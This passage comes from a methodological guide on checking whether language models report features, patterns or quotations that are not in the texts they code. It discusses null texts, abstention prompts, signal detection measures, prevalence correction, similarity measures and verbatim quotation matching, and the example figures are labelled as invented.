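The numbers were the same in both runs, and the only other change was a slight rewording of an instruction not to list all the numbers, which is unlikely to have mattered much. The rise from 26.8% to 78.0% must therefore come almost entirely from the request, so most of the false patterns were avoidable. Llama 3.3 never called a random series random until the request included that option, and then did so 86% of the time. Allowing that answer didn't make the models worse at finding real patterns, since average success on the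 three kinds of ordered series stayed the same or rose slightly.

Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't improve with the permission, while the other four models averaged 90% on the unrestricted random series. The permission helped less when the numbers looked orderly. On increasing random series, the average reached only 56.4%, and on series with one wrong number it rose from 34–42% to 45–54%, depending on the type of rule. Under the original request, o3 described 1, 9, 17, 25, 32 as a series that adds eight each time, although the last step adds seven. These series resemble the close null texts of the previous section, such as the one about the office worker who talks about AI but isn't worried.

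A random series isn't a perfect null text, because an ingenious rule can often fit five numbers. Under the original request, the models labeled the unrestricted random series random only 12.8% of the time, and about half of their successes were rules that happened to work. For 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 correctly gave the rule that every other number falls by 27 while the numbers in between rise by 24. It is even easier to find a theme that happens to fit an interview.

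Caution is also needed because a model, o3, graded all the answers, including its own. The researchers first compared its grades with their own on 21 descriptions of four series. The grades matched on 17, and three of the four mismatches only confused two kinds of correct answer. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. When grading, o3 accepted only 52 of its own 100 answers about unrestricted random series, and the researchers conclude that it produced patterns it recognised as wrong. The rejections are weak evidence of this, because the grading prompt included the rule behind each series. It therefore revealed that the series was random, which o3 hadn't been told when it answered.

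### Forced choices

Some requests don't let the model abstain, because every permitted answer is a claim. For example, if the team asks which of two gardeners is more afraid of losing work to AI, the model has to name one.

Mai, Shao and colleagues gave choices of this kind to nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and to about 100 people per task (*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, 2026). In one task, each person or model was given 39 statements about two groups of animals and had to pick a teammate from one of them. Group A had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and Group B had 9 and 4, so the proportions were the same. People chose the smaller group 46% of the time, and the models chose it 15% of the time on average. In a similar task with good and bad news about two companies, the rates were 40% for people and 31% for the models.

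The models almost always made a choice, as the request required. The researchers discarded the answers that didn't, but this removed 20 of 2,700 answers across the study's three tasks and hardly affected the results.

These percentages don't measure how strongly a model associates the larger group with good behaviour. A slight preference can decide a forced choice nearly every time, as a strong one would. A hundred answers from one model are also more like one person answering a hundred times than like a hundred people, whose preferences partly cancel out. There is also some reason to choose the larger group, since 26 statements are better evidence than 13.

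Still, the number of statements did affect the choice. In a follow-up with four of the models, the larger group or company had a slightly worse record than the smaller one, but the models significantly favoured the larger one in seven of eight comparisons. When both had the same number of statements and the same record, most choices were close to even.

In the third task, the reader imagined noticing a jump in emails between a boss and a coworker, and learning the next day that a promotion had fallen through. The reader then rated to what extent the coworker might be connected to this, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") through 4 ("uncertain") to 7 ("a great deal"). On this and a similar story, people averaged 4.34 and the models averaged 5.37, with GPT-5.2 at 6.24.

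Mai and colleagues treat any average significantly above 4 as an illusory pattern. That is debatable, because the emails are some evidence, and "somewhat likely" (5) isn't an absurd answer. The ratings of four models did change with better evidence, falling to about 2.6 when the researchers added facts against a connection and rising to between 6.6 and 7.0 when they added direct evidence for one. But offering "uncertain" as the midpoint of the scale was evidently not enough to make the models choose it, perhaps because asking "to what extent" already suggests some connection.

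An instruction to consider other explanations and acknowledge uncertainty lowered the ratings of three open-weight models by 17% to 26%. Gemma 2's average fell from 5.12 to 3.80. Such an instruction could also make a model underreport real connections.

### What "Don't make it up" costs

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured this drawback for a stricter instruction. They condensed Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine* to various lengths, inserted made-up facts about its characters, and gave four models 30 questions about each text. Some questions were about stated facts, some required conclusions from those facts, and some were about information that wasn't in the text.

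The standard prompt included an instruction to give the most logical inference if the text didn't state the answer. The stricter prompt added the answer "Not mentioned in the text or story", prohibited any assumption beyond the text, and ended with "Don't make it up." The table gives percentages averaged over all lengths and positions of the facts.

| Model | Stated facts found, standard | Stated facts found, strict | Missing information not invented, standard | Missing information not invented, strict |
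|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4 | 98.0 | 86.5 | 87.0 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 96.4 | 90.3 | 74.1 | 89.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 78.7 | 78.8 | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 86.7 | 91.2 |

The strict prompt had almost no effect on Gemini or Claude. DeepSeek invented fewer answers and still found almost as many stated facts. ChatGPT-5-mini improved the most at not inventing answers, but it missed six more stated facts in every hundred. At its maximum length of 272,000 tokens, the share of stated facts it found fell 17 points, from 89% to 72%, and its score for not inventing answers rose by the same amount, from 73% to 90%.

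A model would probably miss fewer facts in a single interview. The shortest text given to ChatGPT-5-mini was about 27,000 tokens, roughly twice as long as an hour of conversation, and the facts it missed were concentrated in texts longer than 60% of its maximum length.

A low rate of invention can also be misleading by itself. In one set of questions on a full-length text, where most of the facts were near the middle, ChatGPT-5-mini with the strict prompt scored 0% for finding stated facts and 100% for not inventing any. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this *faithfulness masking*, because a model that answers "not mentioned" to every question gets a perfect score for not inventing. In the invented case, a model that abstains on all 50 gardening transcripts deserves little credit if it also abstains on 30 of the 50 transcripts in which office workers voice the fear.

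The strict prompt both offers a way to abstain and prohibits guessing, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suspect that with a softer instruction, a model would miss fewer true answers but invent more, though they didn't test one. The number experiment's permission to say "random" was softer, and it didn't reduce correct answers on the ordered series, although most of those were easy.

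For a first test, it seems better to offer abstention as an answer and leave out the prohibition and any threats or promised rewards. But if the team plans to code the real interviews with a strict prompt, it should test that prompt, because a result for one wording may not hold for another.

### Three sentences out of six

In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) asked GPT-4 for a fixed number of examples of a feature that didn't exist. Linguists use the word *construction* for a grammatical pattern with its own meaning, such as "let alone" in "I can't walk, let alone run". Other researchers had given models the name of a construction, an example, and six sentences, and told them to extract the three that matched. Dunn and Eida did the same, but they made up the names, such as "the Reverted Focus construction" and "the Pristine Exemplar construction".

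The prompts drew on 100 sentences for each of five ordinary sentence types, including passives and sentences with two objects. In each prompt, the example and the six sentences were all of the same type, so there was no grammatical reason to choose any three over the others. GPT-4 received 100 prompts for each combination of five names and five types, or 2,500 in total. It answered only a few times that none of the sentences matched, and once it returned a single sentence.

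Dunn and Eida then asked whether GPT-4 sorted the sentences consistently. A pair of sentences scored 66% if GPT-4 treated them the same way (both extracted or both left behind) in two of three prompts. The averages ranged from 90.3% to 94.5% across the 25 combinations. Dunn and Eida conclude that GPT-4 was applying its own distinctions, which they call hallucinated constructions. They also conclude that a linguist who believed in the Reverted Focus construction would have taken the result as confirmation.

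The scores are less impressive than they look, because most pairs of sentences had little chance to be inconsistent. A prompt with six sentences contains 15 pairs, and 100 sentences form 4,950 pairs. A hundred prompts therefore show an average pair

100 × 15 / 4,950 ≈ 0.3 times.

If the sentences are drawn at random, about 74% of the pairs never appear together, 22% appear once, and fewer than 4% appear twice or more. A pair that appears only once can't be inconsistent, so if such pairs count as 100% consistent, they dominate the average.

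To see what chance would produce, suppose that GPT-4 picked three of the six sentences at random. There are 20 ways to pick three. In four of them both members of a given pair are picked, and in another four both are left behind, so the pair lands on the same side with probability 8/20 = 0.4. Take a pair's score to be the share of its appearances that had the more common outcome. A pair that appears twice has the same outcome both times with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and otherwise scores 50%. Its expected score is

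0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.76.

Pairs that appear three times also average 0.76, and the few that appear more often barely change the result. The score for random sorting then depends on how one treats the pairs that appear once:

| Treatment of pairs that appear once | Expected score for random sorting |
|---|---|
| Counted as consistent, every pair weighted equally | About 97% |
| Counted as consistent, pairs weighted by number of appearances | About 94% |
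| Left out | About 76% |

Dunn and Eida don't say in the paper which treatment they used. If they left these pairs out, a score of 90% to 95% is well above chance. If they included them, GPT-4 did no better than random sorting. The scores were similar for all five names, but GPT-4 could be equally consistent under two names and still group different sentences under each.

Dunn and Eida also divided each sentence type into two clusters, based on which sentences GPT-4 had extracted together. Between 71% and 81% of the sentences appeared only with others from their own cluster, which is harder to attribute to chance. But they don't give the cluster sizes, and a very small cluster would raise this figure by itself. Even a consistent preference could come from something other than grammar, such as a sentence's length or subject.

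They also tried a method that involves no request. They split the sentences of each type into two groups according to the internal representations of a small model, Pythia 1.4B, and trained a classifier to tell the groups apart. It scored between 0.93 and 0.99, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 for the real sentence types. The higher scores are unsurprising because the classifier used the same representations that had defined the groups.

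The most important finding for wording a request is that GPT-4 almost always supplied three examples of a construction that doesn't exist. This finding doesn't depend on the consistency scores. GPT-4's answers were partly reasonable, because all six sentences resembled the example it had been given, and the prompt told it to output only the three sentences. But the answers falsely implied that the other three sentences were different. One of its rare refusals is more revealing, because in it GPT-4 gave a detailed definition of the construction, which Dunn and Eida had made up. It explained that none of the sentences had a possessive pronoun such as "theirs" as the subject of a clause after a verb such as "knew".

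### Asking about an invented feature

Asking about an *invented feature*, one with a made-up name, is a control that helps to separate compliance with the request from prior knowledge. The model can't have learned in pretraining what such a feature looks like. If it reports invented features from null texts as readily as real ones, compliance explains the reports better than specific prior knowledge does.

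The team might ask about "Corvane unease", a term it has made up. It would send the same 50 gardening transcripts and change only the feature's name in the request. A name like "automation unease" would reveal what to write, while a string of random letters might look fake, and the model could then abstain because of the name without using the transcripts. The team should use several names, as Dunn and Eida did, and search for each one first in case it already means something. It also shouldn't add an example or a definition, because the model could then look for the feature described there.

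Suppose the model makes the following numbers of false reports (the figures are invented).

| Request | Fear of losing work to AI | Corvane unease |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe the participant's …" | 47 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| "Does the participant express …, or can this not be determined from the transcript?" | 11 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

Compliance alone could explain nearly all the false reports under the first request. The model may still have a prior about the fear, but because it describes almost anything it is asked to describe, that prior can barely raise the rate of false reports. The prior could still supply their content, such as the resignation and the wish to learn new skills. A difference is easier to detect when the request includes an option to abstain, and with that request the model falsely reports the fear ten more times than the invented feature.

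The team can't attribute all ten of those reports to an association between interviews and AI, because the model can also misread a gardener's worry about frost as a worry about work. It can't make a similar mistake with Corvane unease, which has no established meaning. To test for this kind of misreading, the team can add a real but unrelated feature, such as a fear of flying, after checking that no gardener mentions it. If the model reports a fear of losing work in 11 transcripts and a fear of flying in none, neither compliance nor a general tendency to read fear into the text explains the difference very well. If it reports both about equally often, the team has little reason to suspect a specific expectation about AI and jobs.

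## Comparing the reports from the two kinds of text

Suppose the invented team settles on the plain question, "Does the participant express a fear of losing work to AI?", and asks for a description of the fear if the answer is yes. The model reports the fear in 46 of the 50 relevant transcripts and 20 of the 50 gardening transcripts. The team can compare these rates, and then the descriptions from each set.

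### How often the model reports the fear

The *hit rate* is the share of relevant texts in which the model reports the feature, here 92%. The *false-report rate* is the share of null texts in which it does so, here 40%. Both rates are quite uncertain because they come from only 50 transcripts each. The 95% interval runs from about 81% to 97% for the hit rate and from about 28% to 54% for the false-report rate. These are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples better than the usual "plus or minus" intervals. Even if the model reported the feature in none of the 50 null texts, the false-report rate could still be as high as 7%.

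Abstentions count as not reporting the feature. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people judged whether they were dealing with an AI or a human, leaves "Not sure" answers out of its rates. Excluding them makes sense when every case has a definite answer. But on a null text, "cannot be determined" is an acceptable answer, and leaving it out would inflate the false-report rate.

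A single accuracy figure that combines the two rates depends on the mix of texts. It would be 76% here, but if only one transcript in ten contained the fear, the same model would be right 63% of the time, and a model that never reported the fear would be right 90% of the time. For this reason, *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models confirm false claims about a location, uses signal detection theory instead of raw accuracy.

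### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, separately measures how well a judge distinguishes two kinds of case and how readily the judge answers yes. Here, it assumes that each transcript gives the model some amount of evidence for the fear. This amount varies between transcripts but is higher on average in the relevant ones, and the model reports the fear whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

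*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread in both sets, the two rates are enough to calculate both quantities. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-report rate, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

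d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the team's model, z(0.92) is 1.41 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so

d′ = 1.41 + 0.25 = 1.66

c = −½ (1.41 − 0.25) = −0.58.

A d′ of 0 would mean the model reports the fear equally often in both sets. The negative c means it says yes more readily than a judge with a threshold at the midpoint. If a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 0/50 becomes 0.5/51.

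Suppose a stricter request reduces the hits to 35 and the false reports to 6. The false-report rate falls from 40% to 12%, but d′ is 1.70, almost the same as before, and c has risen to 0.33. On these figures, the model has become more reluctant to report the fear but hardly any better at recognising it.

A model that rarely labels text as AI-written may still be able to tell AI text from human text. In a pilot for *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from people or from an AI. With each of five prompts, every model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked a random AI message above a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-5.4-mini scored only 20% to 34%, so it tended to rank the messages the wrong way round. Reluctance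 to answer "AI" can't explain that, because changing the threshold for an answer doesn't change the ranking.

The assumption of equal spread is doubtful for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions, using the probability of each answer as the evidence. The evidence for correct answers varied more than the evidence for incorrect ones in every condition. If *s* is the spread in the null texts divided by the spread in the relevant ones, an adjusted measure of sensitivity is

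dₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [z(H) − *s* z(F)].

If *s* were 0.6, which is within the range Cacioli found, sensitivity would be 1.89 for the team's original request and 1.49 for the stricter one. The stricter request would then have made the model worse at recognising the fear, although d′ indicated no change. The team can't estimate *s* from one pair of rates. They would have to ask for a confidence rating with each answer and calculate the two rates at several cut-offs.

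### False reports in the real collection

Half of the team's test transcripts contain the fear, but the proportion may be quite different in the interviews it wants to study. Suppose 100 of 1,000 interviews contain the fear. At the rates from the test, the model would report it in 92 of those 100 and in 360 of the other 900. Only 92 of its 452 positive reports would be right, or about 20%.

A model with a hit rate of 92% is therefore wrong four times out of five when it reports the fear, because so many transcripts don't contain it. The rarer the feature, the more the false-report rate matters. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case at Pinterest, where a language model labels content that may break the site's rules. If one view in a thousand goes to content that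 breaks them, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false.

### Correcting the count

If the team only wants to know how common the fear is, it can correct for the false reports. Let θ be the true share of transcripts with the fear. The model's observed rate combines hits and false reports:

observed rate = H θ + F (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate − F) / (H − F) = (0.452 − 0.40) / (0.92 − 0.40) = 0.10.

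Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that grade answers. The correction estimates how many transcripts have the fear but can't identify which ones, so the team still doesn't know which 92 of the 452 reports to believe.

The corrected figure is also much less certain than it looks, because the team estimated H and F from only 50 test transcripts each. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes this uncertainty, and for the team's estimate of 10% it runs from 0 to about 31%. Coding more of the real interviews would hardly narrow it. Even with 500 test transcripts of each kind, it would run from about 0 to 19%.

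Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-report rate, F. An error of one percentage point in F moves the estimate by (1 − θ)/(H − F), or about 1.7 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first and then labelling more of whichever kind of text contributes more uncertainty, which here means reading more null transcripts.

The error in the estimate grows as the hit rate approaches the false-report rate. If H were 50% instead of 92%, a one-point error in F would move the estimate by nine points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, therefore recommends reporting the difference between the two rates before relying on any correction. Very small samples also make the correction unreliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue, one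 error rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected figures for that catalogue were below zero.

The correction assumes that the model makes false reports about the real interviews at the same rate as about the null texts. If the rates differ, adding more test transcripts of the same kind won't help. Suppose the model falsely reports fear in 50% of the interviews with unafraid office workers, not 40%. It then reports fear in 54.2% of the collection, and the corrected figure is 27% when the true figure is 10%. If the false-report rate for office workers is only 30%, the corrected figure is −7%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets impossible values like this to zero. A slightly negative value may be due to chance, but a clearly negative one is better read as a sign that the test rates don't apply to the collection.

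The gardening interviews are therefore useful for exposing the prior but poor material for the correction. Dobi and colleagues estimate error rates on items drawn in the same way as the content they want to measure. The team could likewise pick interviews at random from its 1,000, have coders read them, and use those without the fear as null texts. If 10% of the interviews contain the fear, the team would find 50 null texts in about 56 interviews. Finding 50 with the fear would take about 500, but the estimate depends much less on those. The test set doesn't need the same proportion of relevant texts as the collection, as long as the texts of each kind are typical of those in the collection.

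Comparing groups requires a separate error rate for each group. If nurses get more false reports of fear than accountants do, applying the same correction to both will make nurses look more afraid even if they aren't. Fiedler found this problem when comparing two models' accuracy on biology questions, as graded by a third model. The grader's error rates differed between the two models, and with a shared correction the wrong model came out ahead with high confidence. Separate corrections avoid this bias, but the result may be too uncertain to show which group scores higher. When *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied them to two experimental conditions, the interval for the difference ran from −0.146 to +0.197.

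### A yardstick for "nearly identical"

The rates don't show whether the model describes the gardeners' supposed fear in the same way as the office workers'. Suppose the team scores the similarity of pairs of descriptions from 0 to 1, and descriptions from the office workers' transcripts have an average similarity of 0.82 to those from the gardening transcripts. Two descriptions of the same kind of fear will be fairly similar anyway, so to interpret this score, the team needs to know how similar two descriptions are when the model reads the same transcript twice, and when it reads transcripts from two different office workers.

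| Pair of reports | Average similarity (invented) |
|---|---|
| Two runs on the same relevant transcript | 0.93 |
| Two different relevant transcripts | 0.83 |
| A relevant transcript and a gardening transcript | 0.82 |

The drop from 0.93 to 0.83 means that the descriptions vary with the transcript. But descriptions of two office workers' fears are barely more similar to each other than to descriptions of fears that gardeners never expressed. If the last figure were 0.60, the model would still have a high false-report rate, but its descriptions of gardeners would be noticeably different. If all three figures were 0.93, the choice of transcript would make no measurable difference.

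The closest published comparison shows why the choice of measure matters. In *A Computational Method for Measuring "Open Codes" in Qualitative Analysis*, Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024) had four people and four versions of a language-model coder label 127 messages from an online community for physics software. They then gave one of the machine coders an irrelevant, AI-generated conversation with the same prompt. Its overlap with the other coders' labels fell from 39.6% to 15.6%, and the measured divergence of its labels from theirs rose from 64.9% to 75.7%.

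The text evidently mattered to that coder, because most of the overlap disappeared. Yet 15.6% is still higher than the overlap of any of the four human coders in the main experiment, who had read the right messages and scored between 7.8% and 12.1% when the same model merged the labels. The overlap score favours coders who produce many labels, and the machine produced hundreds, so its higher score doesn't mean that it understood the community better without reading about it. The useful comparison is between the machine's scores on the wrong text and the right text.

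### Words, embeddings and coded values

The simplest measure of similarity is word overlap, the number of distinct words two reports share divided by the number that appear in either. It is easy to check by hand, but it misses paraphrases and can give opposites a high score. "Anxiety about being replaced" shares no words with "worry that software will take over", so the pair scores 0. It shares four of five words with "no anxiety about being replaced", so that pair scores 0.8.

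An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is *cosine similarity*, which measures the angle between two lists treated as directions in space:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It gives paraphrases a high score, but it probably overstates how similar reports on a single theme are, because they all share a subject, a format and a tone. Suppose each report's embedding has length 1 and is the sum of a part common to all the reports and a part of its own, with the common part and the individual parts all at right angles to one another. If the common part accounts for 80% of the squared length, any two reports have a cosine similarity of 0.8, even though their individual parts are unrelated.

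Subtracting the average embedding of all the reports from each one removes much of what they have in common. Chen and colleagues found that a single threshold often failed to separate different labels, which is some indirect evidence that one cut-off for "the same" is unreliable.

Embedding similarity between a report and its own transcript is even less informative. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (Tao, Hiatt et al., 2024) asked models about well-known topics without giving them any text, and compared the answers with Wikipedia passages. For the five topics shown in the paper, the answers closely resembled the passages, even though the models hadn't been given them.

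Coding the reports by hand is slower but easier to interpret. Two people who don't know which transcript a report came from could record its main features on a form: what the participant is afraid of, how strong the fear is, and what she plans to do about it. The team then counts how often two reports have the same value. Some agreement is due to chance, for which Cohen's kappa corrects:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

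If 80% of the reports say that the participant wants to retrain, two reports picked at random agree on this point 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Suppose that reports on the same transcript agree 90% of the time and reports on different transcripts agree 70% of the time. Kappa is 0.69 for the same-transcript pairs and 0.06 for the different-transcript pairs, so whether a report mentions retraining depends a fair amount on the transcript. The team should also give the raw percentages, since a plan that appears in 80% of all reports, including those on gardeners, may be part of a template.

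### How similar are repeated runs?

Published figures for repeated runs are a rough guide at best. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, Jain, Suh and colleagues (2026) ran three models six times each on one interview with a therapist about combining art therapy with ketamine treatment. The average cosine similarity between runs was 0.953 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.926 for GPT-4o and 0.921 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kappa ranged from 0.84 to 0.91.

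These averages are hard to reconcile with other results in the paper. A chart of the individual Gemini comparisons shows values mostly between 0.78 and 0.91, which could hardly average 0.953. The themes were also less stable than one would expect from a kappa of 0.907. Of Gemini's six "consensus" themes, two appeared in five runs, one in four and three in three. A theme that appears in three of six runs is present in both runs or absent from both in only 6 of the 15 possible pairs. Averaged across all six themes, this was true of half the pairs.

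The team should therefore measure agreement between repeated runs of its own model on its own transcripts, with the settings it will use for the real coding. If it turns randomness off, repeated runs may be almost word for word the same, and agreement in any other comparison will look low by contrast. High agreement between runs isn't evidence of careful reading, because a model that always answers from its prior will also give consistent reports.

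### Blind matching

A more direct test is whether a judge, either a person or another model, can tell which transcript a report describes. The team removes the quotations from the report and shows it to the judge along with two transcripts in random order. The judge has to pick the one that the report came from.

Both transcripts should be relevant, because if the alternative is a gardening interview, the judge can pick the office worker from the subject alone. The team can get 50 descriptions by using the request to "describe" the fear and taking one description from each relevant transcript.

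Suppose the judge gets 29 of 50 right, or 58%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 71%. This result is compatible with guessing, since tossing a coin would do at least this well about one time in six. It is also compatible with a modest ability to match the descriptions. If the judge's true success rate were 60%, a test with 50 descriptions would distinguish it from guessing only about a quarter of the time. The team would need around 200 descriptions for a good chance of detecting the difference.

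A low score may result from the judge's errors. To check, the team can have people summarize each participant's fear and give those summaries to the same judge. If the judge matches the human summaries easily but not the model's, the model's descriptions are too generic.

A high score can also mislead. "As a nurse, she is anxious about being replaced" is easy to match if only one of the two participants is a nurse, but the anxiety could still come from the prior. Cheng and colleagues found that models mix stray details from a text into their answers, so this is a real possibility. The team should repeat the test with occupations, names and other incidental details masked. If the score drops to chance, the model was taking those details from the transcript but nothing distinctive about the fear.

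### Shuffling whole texts

In the invented table, the relevant reports' similarity to one another was only 0.01 higher than their similarity to the gardening reports. A *permutation test* estimates how easily chance could produce such a difference. The team pools the descriptions from 46 relevant transcripts and 20 gardening transcripts, labels 46 of the 66 "relevant" at random, and recalculates the difference. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. If only 1% of the shuffles give a difference of 0.01 or more, chance is a poor explanation. If 40% do, the team has no evidence from this test that the two sets of descriptions differ.

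The team has to shuffle transcripts, not individual reports or pairs. If it ran the model five times on each transcript, all five reports should share the same label, because they aren't independent evidence about office workers and gardeners. Similarly, the 920 pairs made from 46 relevant and 20 null descriptions come from only 66 people. Laubrock follows the same principle by keeping each human text together with all the AI texts derived from it.

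For edited transcripts, the team should keep each original with its edited version and swap the labels only within the pair. The number of texts limits how small a p-value the shuffle can produce. With three relevant and three null texts, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't be below 1 in 20.

A permutation test can't establish that two sets of reports are the same, since a small sample may miss a real difference. To establish that, the team needs an interval for the size of the difference. The team can get one by drawing transcripts at random with replacement, recalculating the difference each time (ignoring any pair made up of a report and its own copy), and taking the middle 95% of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses this kind of resampling to estimate how often reviewers make similar points. It resamples whole papers because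 its 65,704 pairs of comments come from only 82 papers.

### When token probabilities are available

Some systems, including any model that the team runs on its own computers, can give the probability of each token. The team can then take a report that the model wrote about a relevant text and calculate how much less likely the model would have been to write it after a null text:

log₂ p(report | relevant text) − log₂ p(report | null text).

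The result is in bits. At zero, the report is equally likely after either text, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of its probability after the relevant text to its probability after the other. Suppose the phrase "anxiety about being replaced" has a probability of 0.30 after an office worker's transcript and 0.24 after a gardening transcript. The result is log₂(0.30/0.24) = log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 bits. The office worker's transcript made the phrase only a quarter more likely, so the phrase is very weak evidence about her in particular.

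For a longer report, the team feeds the same words to the model after each text and adds up the differences in log probability token by token. A single word can inflate the total. If the probability of "copywriters" rises from 0.0005 to 0.128, that word alone adds 8 bits, and the report seems to depend heavily on the transcript even if its account of the fear doesn't. The team should therefore look at the words that describe the fear separately. It should also average the result over several null texts to even out contextual entrainment.

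*Pointwise V-information* is a closely related measure of how much an input helps a given kind of model predict an answer. It also subtracts one log probability from another, but its standard form uses two fine-tuned versions of a model, one trained with the inputs and one trained with an empty input. The measure here uses a single model as it is and replaces the empty input with a real text, so its values aren't interchangeable with published values of pointwise V-information.

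Contextual calibration, the correction that Zhao and colleagues developed for GPT-3, uses the same comparison to adjust an answer. It divides the probability of each label by its probability after a content-free input and rescales the results to add up to 1. With GPT-3's 61.8% for "Positive" as the content-free figure, a real review that it rated 70% positive would come out at

(0.70/0.618) / (0.70/0.618 + 0.30/0.382) ≈ 0.59.

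Most of the apparent enthusiasm was there before the model had read the review.

Many commercial systems don't provide the probabilities this measure needs. When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the report also depends on that reasoning, which differs from run to run. The team can instead run the model many times and count how often a phrase appears, but small differences take many runs to detect. Reliably distinguishing 30% from 24% would take about 850 runs on each text.

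## Checking whether the cited examples are in the text

The team now also asks the model to quote up to three passages that show the fear if the participant expresses it. In this invented run, the model quotes three passages every time it reports the fear, which makes 138 quotations from 46 relevant transcripts and 60 from 20 gardening transcripts. For each quotation, the team must check whether the words are in the transcript and, separately, whether they show the fear.

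### Matching quotations to the transcript

The request should be for the participant's exact words and their location. In *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials*, a study of cancer patients, the researchers first asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 for "key quotes or phrases". This allowed paraphrases, which were hard to verify, so the researchers then required verbatim quotes. To get locations, a team can number the speaking turns in each transcript and ask for the turn number.

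Before searching, a script should normalise both the quotation and the transcript by converting them to lower case, removing punctuation and reducing each run of whitespace to a single space. It should keep common words, which text-matching software often removes, because lists of such words often include "not". Without that word, "I'm not afraid" would match "I'm afraid".

The script then searches for the exact string. If it finds nothing, it looks for near matches. *SFT-TA* (2025), which compares themes written by models with themes written by people, uses a score that also works for quotations:

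similarity = 1 − D / (length of the longer string).

D is the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. The script should compare the quotation with stretches of the transcript of about the same length, because comparing it with the whole transcript would give a large distance even when the quotation is exact. The team should choose a threshold in advance and report it; 0.85 is a reasonable start.

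Someone has to look at every near match. "I am worried about my job" and "I am not worried about my job" differ by 4 characters out of 29, so they score 0.86 and pass.

The score can also be too strict. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025) gives an example from interviews about parenting. A practitioner complained that a therapy programme never had any childcare, then made several false starts before saying "we need to be able to provide". GPT-4o joined the two parts and dropped the 14 words between them without marking the gap. Every quoted word is genuine, but after normalisation the quotation scores only 0.65 against the full passage. To catch such cases, the script can split a quotation into runs of five or six words and search for each run separately.

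The team can then sort the quotations into four groups. In the invented examples below, the participant says in turn 14, "I lie awake thinking the software could do my job," and in turn 52, "I've started looking at courses."

| Result | What the search finds | Quotation in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | The exact string | "I lie awake thinking the software could do my job" |
| Altered | One passage with different wording | "I lie awake thinking the software will do my job" |
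| Stitched together | Genuine parts that aren't next to each other | "I lie awake, I've started looking at courses" |
| Absent | No passage that the quotation could have come from | "I don't know how long they'll still need me" |

The team should also record who is speaking. In *Examining Increased Ritalin and Adderall Use Among Low-Income People Who Use Drugs*, the researchers found no made-up data in Claude's coding, but some of its quotations mixed the interviewer's words with the participant's without identifying the speakers. If the interviewer asks, "Are you afraid that AI will replace you?", the question is in the transcript but isn't evidence that the participant is afraid.

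### Short quotations, paraphrase and translation

A very short quotation can match by accident. If a phrase occurs in ordinary speech with frequency *f* per word, the chance that a transcript of *N* words contains it at least once is about

1 − e^(−*Nf*).

Suppose people say "I'm worried about" once every 20,000 words. For a transcript of 9,000 words, *Nf* is 0.45, so the chance of an accidental match is about 36%. For a made-up sentence of ten words, the chance is practically zero. De Paoli left out quotations of one or two words when he compared GPT-4o's selection with the selection in a published article.

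The team can measure this by searching for each quotation in the other 99 transcripts. If a quotation appears in ten of them, finding it in the right one is weak evidence that the model took it from the text. For quotations of fewer than about six words, the check should also require the turn number to match.

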